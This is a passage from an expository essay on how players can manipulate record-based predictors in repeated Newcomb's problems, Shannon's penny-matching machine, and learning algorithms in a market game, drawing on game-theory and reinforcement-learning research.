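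The proportional predictor is also vulnerable if it counts the whole record instead of the last ten choices. Consider a game of 1,000 rounds. Taking one box in round *k* raises the chance of a full box by 1/*k* in the next round, by 1/(*k* + 1) in the round after that, and so on to the end. These increases add up to roughly ln(1,000/*k*), so taking one box early is worth a great deal and taking one box late is worth very little. The player should take both boxes once

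1,000,000 × ln(1,000/*k*)

is less than the amount in the clear box. With $1,000 there, she waits until the last round. With $900,000, she takes one box for the first 406 rounds and both boxes for the remaining 594. If the predictor fills the box in the first round, before she has any record, she averages about $1,307,000 a round. Even in the last round, after 593 two-boxings in a row, the chance of a full box is still 41 percent.

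A proportional predictor that counts only the last ten choices loses much less to the same player. She takes one box until about nine rounds before the end, then takes both. Over the whole game she gains an average of $4,500 a round, compared with $307,000 against the predictor with the longer memory. More data would help predict someone whose habits never change, but this player exploits a predictor that gives old choices as much weight as new ones.

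### Scoring a round without announcing it

A predictor can also conceal which round matters. In an online discussion of Newcomb's problem, a programmer described a program that plays a series of rounds against a human, only one of which counts. Once its forecasts are more than 90 percent accurate, a threshold the programmer chose, the program makes its forecast for the round that counts, without telling the player that this round is different. A player who takes both boxes along the way has to take one box for a long time before the program again predicts that she will take one box. While playing, the programmer felt that the only way to get the million was to become a one-boxer. The programmer considered this a genuine single-round Newcomb problem because the earlier rounds serve only to make the forecast accurate.

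Another participant replied that the program learns only how often people take one box on average, so it can recognise habitual one-boxers but cannot predict when one of them will take both boxes. Suppose a player takes one box 95 percent of the time, at random. The program forecasts one-boxing every time and is right in 95 percent of rounds, which is enough for it to proceed. If she takes both boxes in the round that counts, the opaque box is certain to be full. Newcomb's predictor is supposed to be reliable for people who take both boxes as well as for people who take one, but this program is wrong every time she takes both.

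The reply is correct, but the program still limits what she can gain. If it always forecasts one-boxing and has to be right more than 90 percent of the time, she can take both boxes in fewer than 10 percent of rounds. On average, that brings her less than $100 in the round that counts, or less than $90,000 if the clear box holds $900,000. To gain more, she would have to know which round counts. The programmer added a display of the accuracy so far, and players could read the source code. If the program counted the first round after its accuracy passed 90 percent, a player who kept track could take one box until then and both boxes in that round. The program could prevent this by stopping at a random time.

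The participant who replied also pointed out that a player who suspects she faces an ordinary record-reader can check by occasionally taking both boxes. This test is expensive if she is wrong. Suppose she thinks a majority predictor and one that foresees each choice are equally likely. With $1,000 in the clear box, taking both boxes once gains her $1,000 in the first case and loses her $999,000 in the second. If she finds a majority predictor, she can earn $500 more per round from then on by alternating, so she needs almost 2,000 further rounds for the test to be worthwhile. With $900,000 in the clear box, she would gain $900,000 or lose $100,000, so the test would be worthwhile even with only one round left.

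### Whether a trained agent would find these strategies

The players so far knew how the predictor worked, or at least what kinds of predictor they might face. A reinforcement learner starts without this knowledge. It tries actions, keeps track of the rewards that follow, and comes to prefer the actions that have led to the highest rewards. Whether it would learn to manipulate a predictor depends largely on what information it has when it acts.

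Suppose the learner can see its own last ten choices, so there are 1,024 possible records. Against the majority predictor, the current record and action determine both the reward and the next record. This is a Markov decision process, the standard setting for reinforcement learning, in which common algorithms can learn the best policy (a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random) if they explore enough. If the learner gives enough weight to later rewards, it will learn to take one box half the time, even if it has no idea that anyone is predicting it. If it gives weight only to the current reward, it will take both boxes every time.

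Some predictors respond to the learner's policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) calls such settings Newcomblike decision processes. In these processes, rewards and later states can depend on the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions, as well as on the action it takes. The paper's example is a self-driving car. If engineers test careful driving on randomly chosen days, other drivers behave the same on all days, and careful driving looks good. Once such cars are common and known to be careful, drivers cut them off, and journeys take much longer than the test suggested.

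In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the clear box holds 5. The predictor fills the opaque box with a probability equal to the agent's probability *p* of taking one box. This is the proportional rule again, except that the predictor reads *p* directly instead of estimating it from a record. The agent's expected reward is 5 + 5*p*, so its best policy is to always take one box, for a reward of 10. Yet for any given policy, taking both boxes yields 5 more than taking one.

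Bell and colleagues studied value-based learners, which estimate the reward for each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They proved that if such a learner settles on a policy, and its estimates become accurate for that policy, the policy is ratifiable. Under a ratifiable policy, every action the agent takes is the best one available, given that it follows that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes every time.

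When the learner almost always takes one box, the predictor nearly always fills the opaque box, so taking one box gives about 10. Now and then the learner tries taking both boxes and gets about 15. After enough of these trials, its estimate for taking both is higher, and it switches. The opaque box is then nearly always empty, so taking both gives about 5 while taking one gives about 0, and the learner has no reason to go back. This happens because the learner only compares actions under its current policy and doesn't compare policies.

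A learner that stops exploring can avoid this. It may settle on any policy that always picks the same action, including one-boxing, because it no longer tries the other action often enough to find that it pays more. If it settles on one-boxing, it earns twice as much as the learner that explores forever, because it never corrects an error in its estimates.

Bell and colleagues also proved a result about learners that do not settle on a policy but whose choices approach fixed frequencies. If such a learner keeps taking several actions, each in a fixed share of rounds, those actions must all pay the same when the learner takes each of them all the time. In this version of Newcomb's problem, always taking one box pays 10 and always taking both pays 5, so the learner can't end up dividing its choices between the two in any stable proportion. In other games, learners may never become stable. In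 simulations of rock-paper-scissors with heavy penalties for losing, against an opponent that used the learner's own probabilities, the learners moved from one action to another in longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues conjecture that this goes on forever, but have not proved it.

These results depend on the predictor responding to the agent's policy. Bell and colleagues note that the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process if the predictor instead forecasts each act with a fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomise in a way the predictor fails to foresee. The agent then usually finds the million when it takes one box, and learns to take one box.

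An agent that compares whole policies avoids the trap. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built one. Infra-Bayesian agents treat some questions about their environment as ones to which they can assign no sensible probabilities, and choose the policy with the best result in the worst case they consider possible. In the Newcomb experiment, the clear box held $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. A predictor with accuracy *α* read the agent's probability *p* of taking one box and forecast one-boxing with probability *p*(2*α* − 1) + (1 − *α*). The agent's expected payoff therefore changes with *p* at the rate

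10(2*α* − 1) − 1

This is positive when *α* is above 0.55, the same threshold that Lewis's formula gives for these amounts. The agent correctly took one box when *α* was above the threshold and both boxes when it was below. Randomising does not help here, because the predictor has no cut-off for the agent to stay just above.

Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, and it learned nothing during the rounds. Its caution about unknown environments had no effect, because it knew the environment completely. The experiment shows that an agent that evaluates policies will choose the right one when it knows how the predictor behaves. It did not test whether such an agent could learn from experience what kind of predictor it faces.

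In another experiment by Aryal and colleagues, the same kind of agent chose repeatedly between two arms, each of which paid 1 or nothing. It knew that the first arm's chance of paying was between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8, and that these chances might change at any time, possibly because an opponent changed them. The agent always chose the second arm, because its worst case was better. It would have done so even if the first arm had paid more in every round so far, since an opponent could have been making that arm look attractive in order to exploit the agent later. If the chances had stayed at 0.7 and 0.4, the agent would have kept earning an average of 0.4 a round when it could have earned 0.7. A predictor that was equally suspicious of good records would be immune to players who build them up to exploit it, but it would also ignore the records of honest people.

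## Shannon's penny-matching machine

In the game of matching pennies, a player chooses heads or tails, and a machine tries to guess which. The machine scores a point if it guesses correctly, and the player scores a point if it does not. The player therefore wants every forecast to be wrong, whereas a one-boxer in Newcomb's problem wants the predictor to foresee that she will take one box.

In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and the information theorist Claude Shannon each built a machine that played this game against colleagues at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company. Hagelbarger built his as a step toward a computer that could adjust to a changing environment. In *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956), he explained that such a computer might be valuable to a telephone company, which serves large numbers of people whose needs keep changing.

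### What the machines stored

Both machines used relays, electrically operated switches, as memory. In *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020) set out each machine's rules and rebuilt both machines in software.

SEER distinguished eight situations by whether it had won the round before last, whether it had then repeated or changed its guess, and whether it had won the last round. For each situation it kept a counter, which went up by one when repeating its guess would have won and down by one when changing would have won. The counter stopped at +3 and −3, so that old results could not outweigh recent ones for long. SEER also stored whether it had won on its last two visits to each situation. If it had won both times, it followed the counter. If it had won once, it followed the counter with probability 3/4, and if it had lost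 both times, it guessed at random.

Shannon's machine of 1953 needed about half as many relays. It also distinguished eight situations, but defined them from the player's point of view. For example, if she won a round with heads, played heads again and lost, she was in the situation "won, repeated, lost". For each situation, the machine stored whether she had repeated or changed her choice the last two times she was in it. If she had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted that she would do it again. Otherwise, it guessed at random.

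### Playing against the memory

A player who keeps track of this memory knows when the machine will predict and what it will predict, so she can do the opposite and be certain to win. The two stored behaviours then differ, and the machine guesses at random the next time the same situation comes up. If she repeats her last behaviour on that turn, the stored behaviours match again, and she can beat the machine's next prediction in that situation.

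The table shows six visits to one situation. Other rounds may come between them, but they do not change what the machine has stored for this situation. On the two visits before the table begins, she changed her choice and then repeated it.

| Visit | Stored behaviours | Machine | Player | Her chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | changed, repeated | guesses at random | repeats | 50% |
| 2 | repeated, repeated | predicts "repeat" | changes | 100% |
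| 3 | repeated, changed | guesses at random | changes | 50% |
| 4 | changed, changed | predicts "change" | repeats | 100% |
| 5 | changed, repeated | guesses at random | repeats | 50% |
| 6 | repeated, repeated | predicts "repeat" | changes | 100% |

She can expect to win 4.5 of the six rounds, or 75 percent. No other strategy does better in the long run, because every sure win leaves two different behaviours in the machine's memory for that situation, and she then has to play at least one round there at even odds before the machine predicts again. At the start of the game, when the memory is empty, she needs one extra round at even odds in each situation.

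The 75 percent win rate depends on the machine needing only two matching behaviours before it predicts. According to Shannon's memo, as quoted in Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023), the machine plays at random if a pattern is "not repeated at least twice". That could also mean the behaviour must occur three times. She would then need two rounds at even odds to set up each sure win, and would win only two rounds in three. But a book review in the South China Morning Post puts the machine's memory at 16 bits, exactly enough to store two behaviours in each of eight situations, and Breazu and colleagues read the rule the same way.

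She is deceiving the machine, since she sets up its predictions so that she can make them false. Setting them up costs her nothing, because heads and tails are equally good against a machine that is guessing at random. In repeated Newcomb's problem, by contrast, one-boxing costs $1,000 each time.

Most of her advantage comes from knowing the memory rather than from shaping it. Suppose she takes every sure win and tosses a coin in the other rounds. After each toss, the stored behaviours have an even chance of matching. She therefore plays an average of two coin-toss rounds for every sure win, and wins two rounds in three. Planning ahead raises her win rate from 67 to 75 percent.

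A predictor can reduce the gain from manipulation by changing its guesses more gradually. LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)* reproduces a version of Shannon's program from the 1970s, which keeps a running tally for each situation. When the tally is even, the program guesses at random. When one behaviour is ahead by one, the program predicts it with probability 75 percent, and when one is ahead by two or more, the program always predicts it. A player who knows the tally can move it from even to one ahead, winning 50 percent of the time, and then back to even, winning 75 percent of the time, for an average of 62.5 percent. Moving it from one ahead to two wins 25 percent of the time and moving it back always wins, which gives the same average. If the program took five equal steps from even odds to certainty, the player could average at most 55 percent, but the program would also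 be slower to exploit a player who has a real habit.

SEER protects itself partly in this way and partly by monitoring its results. It predicts with certainty only after winning twice in a row in the same situation, and it stops predicting there after two losses. Shannon's machine, by contrast, never checks whether its predictions were right.

### Tossing a coin

A player who does not know the machine's rules can expect to win half the rounds by tossing a coin for every choice, whatever the machine guesses. If she plays heads with any other probability *p*, a machine given *p* can win more than half the rounds by always guessing the more likely side. Her Stackelberg value, the most she can get by openly committing to a strategy, is therefore 50 percent of the rounds. The player who tracks the memory of Shannon's machine wins 75 percent.

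A player who chooses by flipping a coin can expect to win only half the rounds, even if the machine predicts badly. If it always guesses heads, for example, she could win every round by playing tails, but flipping a coin would still win her only half. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a player can profit from choosing at random if the predictor fills the opaque box for anyone more likely than not to take only that box.

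*Mind Reader*, Satat's student project at MIT, tested this protection on a stronger predictor. The program combined 26 simple predictors, some of them modelled on Shannon's machine and SEER, and gave more weight to those that had been right. In a match to 500 points against a computer that chose at random, the program was wrong about half the time, and the match lasted 997 of a possible 999 rounds.

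People find it hard to do what that computer did. In the 1930s, the psychologist Louis Goodfellow worked on a radio show that invited listeners to receive sequences of five symbols by telepathy. The science writer William Poundstone recounts in Mother Jones' *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (2014) that Goodfellow realised the listeners were inventing their answers, and that most of them invented the same kinds of sequence. When he asked people to imagine five coin tosses, 78 percent began with heads. The radio audience's favourite sequence was the equivalent of heads, heads, tails, heads, tails, which they chose nearly 30 times as often as five tails. A fair coin produces each of these sequences once in 32 tries on average.

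People avoid long runs because they expect a short sequence to look as well mixed as a long one. A machine can exploit this by guessing that a player who has chosen tails three times in a row will now switch. Goodfellow's subjects had no opponent and nothing to lose by being predictable, so his figures may exaggerate how badly a careful player would do. But players of matching pennies also learn after every round whether they won, and Shannon designed his eight situations to detect habits in how they react to winning or losing.

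### Results against people and each other

SEER won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds against people, or 53.3 percent. That is 320 more than half. A machine guessing at random would finish within about 100 of half in 95 percent of series this long. People were therefore predictable, but only slightly, at least to a machine with so little memory.

The South China Morning Post's reviewer wrote that Shannon's machine beat all comers. Poundstone writes that it beat everyone except Shannon himself, though he does not say how often Shannon won. Shannon explained that he ran the machine's procedure in his head to work out its prediction, then did the opposite. Nobody else managed this, perhaps because following the whole strategy requires a player to remember two behaviours for each of eight situations and update one of them after every round.

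The engineers also connected the two machines through a third that acted as umpire and had them play several thousand games. Shannon's machine won by about 55 to 45, which Hagelbarger attributed to its agility. Once SEER's counter has reached +3, it needs four results in the other direction before it points the other way. Shannon's machine abandons a prediction after one contrary choice and makes the opposite prediction after two.

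Breazu and colleagues ran ten matches between their software versions of Shannon's machine and SEER. Shannon's machine led in seven matches after 50 rounds and in all ten after 100, when the average score was 55.8 to 44.2. They attribute the slow start to the machines' empty memories, which leave both guessing more or less at random.

They then wrote a predictor with a longer memory. It finds the longest stretch of recent play that has occurred before and predicts that its opponent will make the same move that followed it then. After 200 rounds, it had won all ten matches against each machine, by an average of 112.6 to 87.4 against SEER and 113.7 to 86.3 against Shannon's machine. It won 57 percent of rounds against Shannon's machine, whereas a player who knows the rules can win 75 percent. The longer-memory predictor had to learn the machine's habits during play, and it did not choose moves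 to set up predictions that it could defeat.

### Predicting how far the other side reasons

The strategy that wins 75 percent of rounds follows a pattern. In every situation, the player repeats her choice twice, changes it twice, and starts again. A machine that recorded what she does after each pair of stored behaviours would have 32 cases to learn, four for each situation, and would guess every choice correctly after seeing each case once. If she knew how that machine worked, she could exploit it too, and so on without end. A player who reasons one level ahead of the machine wins, but one who assumes it is simpler than it is can lose every round. She can avoid this risk at every level only by playing randomly.

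Shannon remarked that his machine's method was closer to Edgar Allan Poe's than to that of John von Neumann, the founder of game theory. In Poe's story "The Purloined Letter", a schoolboy wins at a similar guessing game by judging how cunning his opponents are. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that takes a similar approach, using a theory that classifies players by how many steps of reasoning they take about each other.

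In this version of the game, the computer hides a treasure on the left or the right, and the player wins if she digs on the correct side. A level-0 player expects the computer to hide the treasure where it was last time. A level-1 player thinks the computer is at level 0, so she expects it to avoid the side where she last dug. At each further level, she assumes the computer reasons one step further. After four levels, the choices start to repeat.

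| Player's level | Where she digs | After a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | where the treasure was | same side | other side |
| 1 | where she did not dig last time | other side | other side |
| 2 | where the treasure was not | other side | same side |
| 3 | where she dug last time | same side | same side |

One choice is not enough to identify a player's level, since players at levels 0 and 3, for example, both dig on the same side again after a win. The program therefore assigns a probability to each level and updates it by Bayes' rule after every round. It allows for players who change level after winning or losing, and for players who occasionally depart from their level. It then usually hides the treasure on the side where it predicts she won't dig. Even if it assigned her level a probability of 1, it would choose the other side about 5 percent of the time, which makes its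 method harder for her to work out.

Thirty volunteers each played 150 rounds against this program and 150 against one that chose at random, without knowing that their opponent had changed. The first program beat 27 of them. The random program's score averaged close to zero.

Tian and colleagues suggest that people move between levels of reasoning as they play. The scores give only weak support to this, because the four levels correspond exactly to the four combinations of staying or switching after a win and staying or switching after a loss. A program that tracked whether players switch after wins and after losses, as Shannon's machine did in more detail, could exploit the same habits without modelling their reasoning. The volunteers also did not know how the program worked, so the experiment measured how predictable they were, not how well the program would resist deliberate manipulation.

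### When knowing the forecast does harm

Shannon won by working out the machine's forecast before he chose. In a version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor", the same ability can cost an agent a million dollars. The predictor has less computing power than the agent, so it cannot run all of the agent's reasoning, but it can examine the agent's program and draw general conclusions about it. The agent can reproduce the predictor's entire calculation before choosing.

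Suppose the agent finds out the forecast and treats it as a fact that its choice cannot alter. Taking both boxes then pays $1,000 more whatever the forecast is, so the agent takes both. The predictor can predict this without following the agent's calculation, just from the fact that the agent will find out the forecast and then take whatever pays more. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

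An evidential decision theorist who could not calculate the forecast would take one box and leave with $1,000,000. A causal decision theorist would take both boxes whether or not she could calculate it. The ability to calculate the forecast therefore harms only those who would otherwise have taken one box.

The two games differ in how the agent replies to the forecast, and in what a predictor can do if it expects that reply.

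| | Matching pennies | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Best reply to a known forecast | the opposite of the forecast | both boxes, whatever the forecast |
| A predictor that expects this reply | cannot make a definite forecast that comes true, so it does best to guess at random | forecasts two-boxing, and is right |
| Result for the agent | wins half the rounds | gets $1,000 |

In matching pennies, a player who can calculate the forecast wins more than half the rounds if the machine doesn't account for her ability, as Shannon's didn't. If the machine does account for it, only a random choice that she cannot calculate can stop her from winning more than half. She could win half by tossing a coin anyway, so the ability never leaves her worse off. In Newcomb's problem, however, she takes both boxes whatever the forecast, so the predictor can forecast this correctly and withhold the million.

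Being able to calculate the predictor's forecast would also do no harm in Newcomb's problem if the predictor followed a fixed rule and ignored what the agent knows. Against the majority predictor, which only counts her last ten choices, a player with this ability can tell in which rounds taking both boxes will leave her better off overall. The ability harms her only if the predictor anticipates how she will use it and the game rewards being predictable.

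Some people think the agent is mistaken to treat the forecast as fixed. They argue that a reliable predictor forecasts one-boxing only for agents that will take one box, and that reproducing the predictor's calculation does not change this, so the agent should still take one box. A causal theorist would still take both, for the same reason as in the original problem.

A mathematical version of the problem suggests that computing power does not decide the outcome. The agent and the predictor are both programs that search for proofs about what the agent will do and what it will receive. If the agent's axioms are strong enough to prove that the predictor's reasoning is sound, the agent can prove that taking only the opaque box yields $1,000,000. It takes that box, which the predictor has filled. If the agent can search through far more proofs than the predictor but has weaker axioms, it can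 work out the forecast but cannot prove that the forecast will be correct. It then takes both boxes, and the opaque one is empty because the predictor has proved that the agent would take both.

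## People against learning algorithms in a market game

Shannon could beat his machine because he had designed it, but most people facing a learning predictor have to work out how it learns while playing against it. To test how well people do this, Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues had 681 people play a market game against computer programs that adjusted to the players' choices, without telling the players how the programs worked (*Rage Against the Machines*, 2008).

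The researchers were looking for strategic teaching, in which a player gives up payoff now so that a learning opponent later acts in ways that benefit her. Someone who takes one box in a repeated Newcomb's problem to keep the box full next week is doing the same thing.

### The market

The player and the program each run a firm, and both firms sell the same product. In each of 40 rounds, both choose how many units to produce without seeing the other's choice. The price is 109 minus the total number of units, but it never falls below zero, and each unit costs 1 to make. A firm that produces *q* units while its rival produces *r* therefore earns

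*q* × (108 − *q* − *r*)

If the total is above 109, the price stays at zero and the firm loses 1 on every unit.

The best response to a rival that produces *r* is to produce (108 − *r*)/2. When both firms produce 36, each is making its best response to the other, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The table compares this with some other outcomes.

| | Player produces | Rival produces | Player earns | Rival earns |
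|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 36 | 36 | 1,296 | 1,296 |
| Player leads, rival responds | 54 | 27 | 1,458 | 729 |
| Both hold back | 27 | 27 | 1,458 | 1,458 |
| Both produce 54 | 54 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

A player who could openly commit to 54 units would earn 1,458, her Stackelberg value, because the rival's best response is 27. Randomising would not raise this, since the rival responds to her average quantity and she earns less when her quantity varies around that average.

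Nobody could make a binding commitment in the experiment, but a player could produce 54 round after round until the program adjusted. If the program starts at 36, she earns 972 in the first round, which is 324 less than at the Nash equilibrium. If it then drops to 27, she earns 162 more than at the equilibrium in each later round and recovers her loss in two rounds.

### Five learning rules

Each program followed one of five rules that economists and psychologists have used to describe how people learn.

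| Rule | What it takes from the player's record | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | her last quantity | whatever would pay most if she repeated that quantity |
| Fictitious play | all her past quantities | whatever would pay most on average if she chose each quantity as often as she has so far |
| Imitation | her last quantity and profit | her quantity if she earned more, otherwise its own last quantity |
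| Reinforcement learning | only her effect on its own profits | a random quantity, more often one close to those that have earned it most in total |
| Trial and error | only her effect on its latest change in profit | 4 units more or less than before, continuing in the same direction if its profit rose and reversing if it fell |

Only the best-response and fictitious-play programs forecast what the player will do. She can manipulate the others by changing what they earn or copy, but they have no forecast that she could make false.

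In a pilot study, participants guessed the algorithms' rules too easily, so Dürsch and colleagues added random errors to every algorithm except reinforcement learning, which is already random. Best response, fictitious play and imitation typically missed the quantity their rules prescribed by a unit or two, and trial and error went the wrong way a fifth of the time. The researchers told participants only that a fixed algorithm chose the other firm's output and could not see their current choice.

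Of the 681 first-time players, 631 took part online and 50 in a laboratory in Bonn. Online players could return to face the same program as often as they liked, and one played 31 times. The laboratory players all played twice. Repeat plays by both groups added 580 games.

### What the players earned

First-time players averaged slightly less than 1,296 a round against best response, fictitious play, and trial and error. They earned less against reinforcement learning, and less than half as much against imitation as against the first three. Repeaters generally did better and averaged more than 1,296 against best response and fictitious play.

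Repeaters did better partly because more of them played as a leader. Against best response, 32 percent of repeaters produced at least 50 units in 36 or more of the 40 rounds, compared with 19 percent of first-time players. Against trial and error, the shares were 25 and 14 percent. People who came back may have been keener or better at the game to begin with, so the difference between the groups may overstate what one person learns by playing again. Players improved less in the laboratory, where everyone had to play twice.

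People could earn a lot either by teaching the programs or by guessing their next quantities well. To separate the two, Dürsch and colleagues simulated a player who knows what the program is about to produce, errors included, and chooses the most profitable quantity for that round, ignoring later ones. Repeaters earned more than this simulated player did against the best-response, reinforcement-learning, and trial-and-error programs. Since they could not have predicted better than a player who is always right, they must have gained by changing what the programs did next.

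Fictitious play was harder to teach because it gives old rounds as much weight as new ones. Suppose a player produces 36 for ten rounds and then switches to 54. A best-response program produces 27 after a single round at 54. A fictitious-play program still produces about 31 after ten such rounds, and she is still earning less than 1,296. Against this program she should start at 54, so that there are no earlier rounds at 36 to offset. In the experiment, players gained an advantage over fictitious play only gradually, and it ended up earning more than 1,000 a round, the most of the five programs.

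Of the 100 players with the highest scores, 52 played against reinforcement learning, including nine of the top ten. Luck explains much of this, because the program comes to favour whichever quantities happened to earn it money early on, and these are sometimes very small. The best player averaged 2,117 a round because the program settled at around 10 units and the player produced roughly the best response to that. This player was new to the game, could see only the previous round, and described the strategy with a German expression for a rule of thumb. The average player did worse against reinforcement learning than against three of the other programs, so these high scores are poor evidence that people know how to manipulate it.

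The players also had different incentives. Those in the laboratory received a euro for every 9,000 points, while online players competed only for a place on a public high-score table. Online players averaged 48.7 units and laboratory players 42.3. To find out why, Dürsch and colleagues ran two more groups in the laboratory, one with a flat payment of €10 and one with no payment. These groups averaged 47.7 and 48.5 units, so pay for performance made people less aggressive, and being in a laboratory made little difference. Players paid for performance still produced more than every program except imitation. Against trial and error, however, they averaged only 38.5 units, barely above the equilibrium quantity, so the evidence that people taught that program comes mainly from players who had no money at stake.

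### A cycle that beats open commitment

Against the best-response program, one online player found a better strategy than leading. The player repeatedly produced 108, 70, 54 and 42 units in turn, with only slight variations. Leaving aside the program's random errors, this cycle earns an average of 1,520 a round. Schipper (2019), in *Dynamic Exploitation of Myopic Best Response*, showed that the best possible plan against this program is also a cycle, with an average of 1,522 a round. In whole units, that cycle is 108, 68, 54 and 41.

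The program expects the player to repeat her last quantity, so it can be wrong in every round of the cycle.

| Round | Program expects | Program produces | Player produces | Price | Player earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 33.5 | 108 | 0 | −108 |
| 2 | 108 | 0 | 68 | 41 | 2,720 |
| 3 | 68 | 20 | 54 | 35 | 1,836 |
| 4 | 54 | 27 | 41 | 41 | 1,640 |

The four profits add up to 6,088, or 1,522 a round. In the first round, the player floods the market and sells everything at a price of zero. The program predicts another flood and produces nothing in the second round, leaving the market to her. She could earn 2,916 by producing 54 units, but she produces 68 and earns 196 less so that the program will produce only 20 units in the third round instead of 27. In the fourth round, she produces 41, her best response to the program's 27. She has no reason to give up profit this time, because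 she is about to flood the market again and the program's reply to her 41 units will not matter.

A greedier version does worse than honest leadership. If she alternates between 108 and 54, she loses 108 in one round and earns 2,916 in the next, for an average of 1,404. She profits from the flood only if she spreads its effect over several rounds.

A leader who always produces 54 manipulates the program without deceiving it, since the program correctly forecasts 54. The cycle does deceive the program, and it earns more than any open commitment because a rival that knew the plan would respond to each round's quantity instead of the previous round's. Leading adds 162 a round to the equilibrium profit, and deception adds another 64. Both strategies reduce the program's profit, to 729 a round against a leader and about 432 against the cycle.

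The cycle also depends on the price floor. If prices could go below zero, the player would lose about 3,600 instead of 108 by flooding the market in the first round, and the cycle would average less than 650. Schipper presents the market with a price floor as an exception to a large class of games in which the best manipulation follows a more regular pattern.

A predictor that looked for patterns could stop this. If the program learned the cycle and chose its best response to each upcoming quantity, the player's average would fall to 1,048, well below her Nash equilibrium payoff. Looking for patterns would gain the program nothing against a leader, because it already forecasts her quantity correctly.

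The player who found the cycle faced the program three times and left two comments, "tried to trick him" and "tricked him", but ranked only 61st overall, four places below a player who produced 55 units in all 40 rounds. That constant plan has an expected profit of about 1,458 a round, and the program's random errors happened to favour it. A programming mistake also made the program produce half a unit too little on average, which is worth about 27 a round to a leader. Over 40 rounds, this noise could easily hide an advantage of 64 a round.

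### Why nobody exploited the imitator

Leading fails against imitation because the program copies the leader. If a player produces 54 and earns more than the program, the program produces 54 in the next round, and both firms earn nothing if the player stays at 54.

The imitator is also very hard to outscore. Both firms make the same profit on each unit, so the player's lead in a single round is

(*q* − *r*)(108 − *q* − *r*) = (108*q* − *q*²) − (108*r* − *r*²)

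Each quantity therefore has a score, 108*q* − *q*², and the player's lead in a round is her score minus the imitator's. The highest possible score is 2,916, at 54 units. An imitator that starts at 40 has a score of 2,720. If the player produces 54 at once, she leads by 196 in that round, but the imitator then copies her and her total lead can grow no further. If she goes to 47 first and then to 54, she leads by 147 and then by 49, for the same total. Whatever she does, and however long the game lasts, she cannot get more than 196 points ahead of this imitator if it makes no errors. The price floor can only make her lead smaller.

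Three of the experimenters, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, generalised this argument in *Unbeatable Imitation* (2010). They considered an opponent who knows she faces an imitator, knows where it will start, never makes a mistake, and cares only about finishing ahead. They proved that in many games her total lead cannot exceed the largest lead possible in a single round. This holds in every symmetric game with two actions, and whenever the lead is the sum of a separate score for each player's action, as it is here. The second group includes many models of arms races, contributions to public goods, and price competition between firms with slightly different products.

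The exceptions resemble rock-paper-scissors. An imitator that has just lost with rock to paper plays paper next and loses to scissors. It then plays scissors and loses to rock. Duersch and colleagues proved that in a symmetric game with finitely many actions, an opponent can gain an unlimited lead over an imitator if and only if the game contains a set of actions in which each one earns less than some other action in the set when the two are played against each other. The theorem does not cover matching pennies because that game is not symmetric.

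These results are about who finishes ahead, but an imitator can stay level with its opponent while both earn very little. In the market game, a player facing an error-free imitator that starts at 40 can never get it to produce less than 40, because it copies only quantities at least as close to 54 as its own. In the long run, she does best by producing 34. She then earns 1,156 a round, which is less than at the Nash equilibrium, while the imitator earns 1,360.

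The imitator's random errors tended to push its output up, and both firms' profits fell as the game went on. When an error took its output above the player's, it usually earned more than she did and stayed there, but when an error took its output below hers, it earned less and raised its output again by copying her. No player averaged as much as 1,296 against it. Some repeat players seem to have understood the problem, since 16 percent of them began with five rounds of 30 units or fewer, compared with 1 percent of first-time players.

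Imitation can do better in a game where copying does not destroy the profits. In the prisoner's dilemma that Gauthier discussed, an imitator that starts by cooperating loses at most one round to a defector, who gets 3 once and 1 from then on. A player who wants the highest total over a long game will therefore cooperate, and both will get 2 every round. But if the imitator starts by defecting, the other player cannot get it to change, because it never earns less than she does.

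Imitation can defend a predictor only in narrow cases, because the imitator must have the same options as its opponent and see what the opponent earned. A lender cannot protect himself by copying a borrower, who has different options, and Newcomb's predictor cannot copy the agent because it does not choose which boxes to take.

### Teaching people and better programs

Two firms that both follow the best-response rule end up at the Nash equilibrium in this market, and so do two firms that both follow fictitious play. Schipper (2015) showed in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* that a patient player can secure at least her Stackelberg value, on average over all games, against any rule that learns to play equilibria without knowing her payoffs. The result covers fictitious play but not imitation, because two firms that both produce 54 are not in equilibrium. Schipper did not know what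 the best plan against fictitious play would look like.

People can also find weaknesses in computer opponents in games with no market. In *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, Sundvall and Dyson (2022) had people play rock-paper-scissors against exploitable programs. Participants learned to exploit them even when this meant dropping a choice that had just won or keeping one that had just lost, which goes against a common habit. People in the market game had a harder task, because a leader loses money first and cannot be sure that the program will respond.

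Some programs are better opponents than the five that Dürsch and colleagues used. Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014), in *Learning in Repeated Games*, point out that most learning algorithms adapt too slowly to be tested against people, who will not play more than about 100 rounds. They tested one of a newer group of faster learners, and it did as well as people or better. Its opponents were still working out what they faced, though, and a player who knew the algorithm would be a harder test.

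People seem less inclined to exploit one another than to exploit programs. In an earlier experiment by Huck, Normann and Oechssler with a very similar market, pairs of people produced about 9 percent less than the equilibrium quantity. Players facing programs produced 33 percent more than the equilibrium quantity, or 17 percent more in the laboratory. Dürsch and colleagues suggest that people may think it unfair to lead against another person, may fear retaliation, or may expect a person to be harder to fool than a program.

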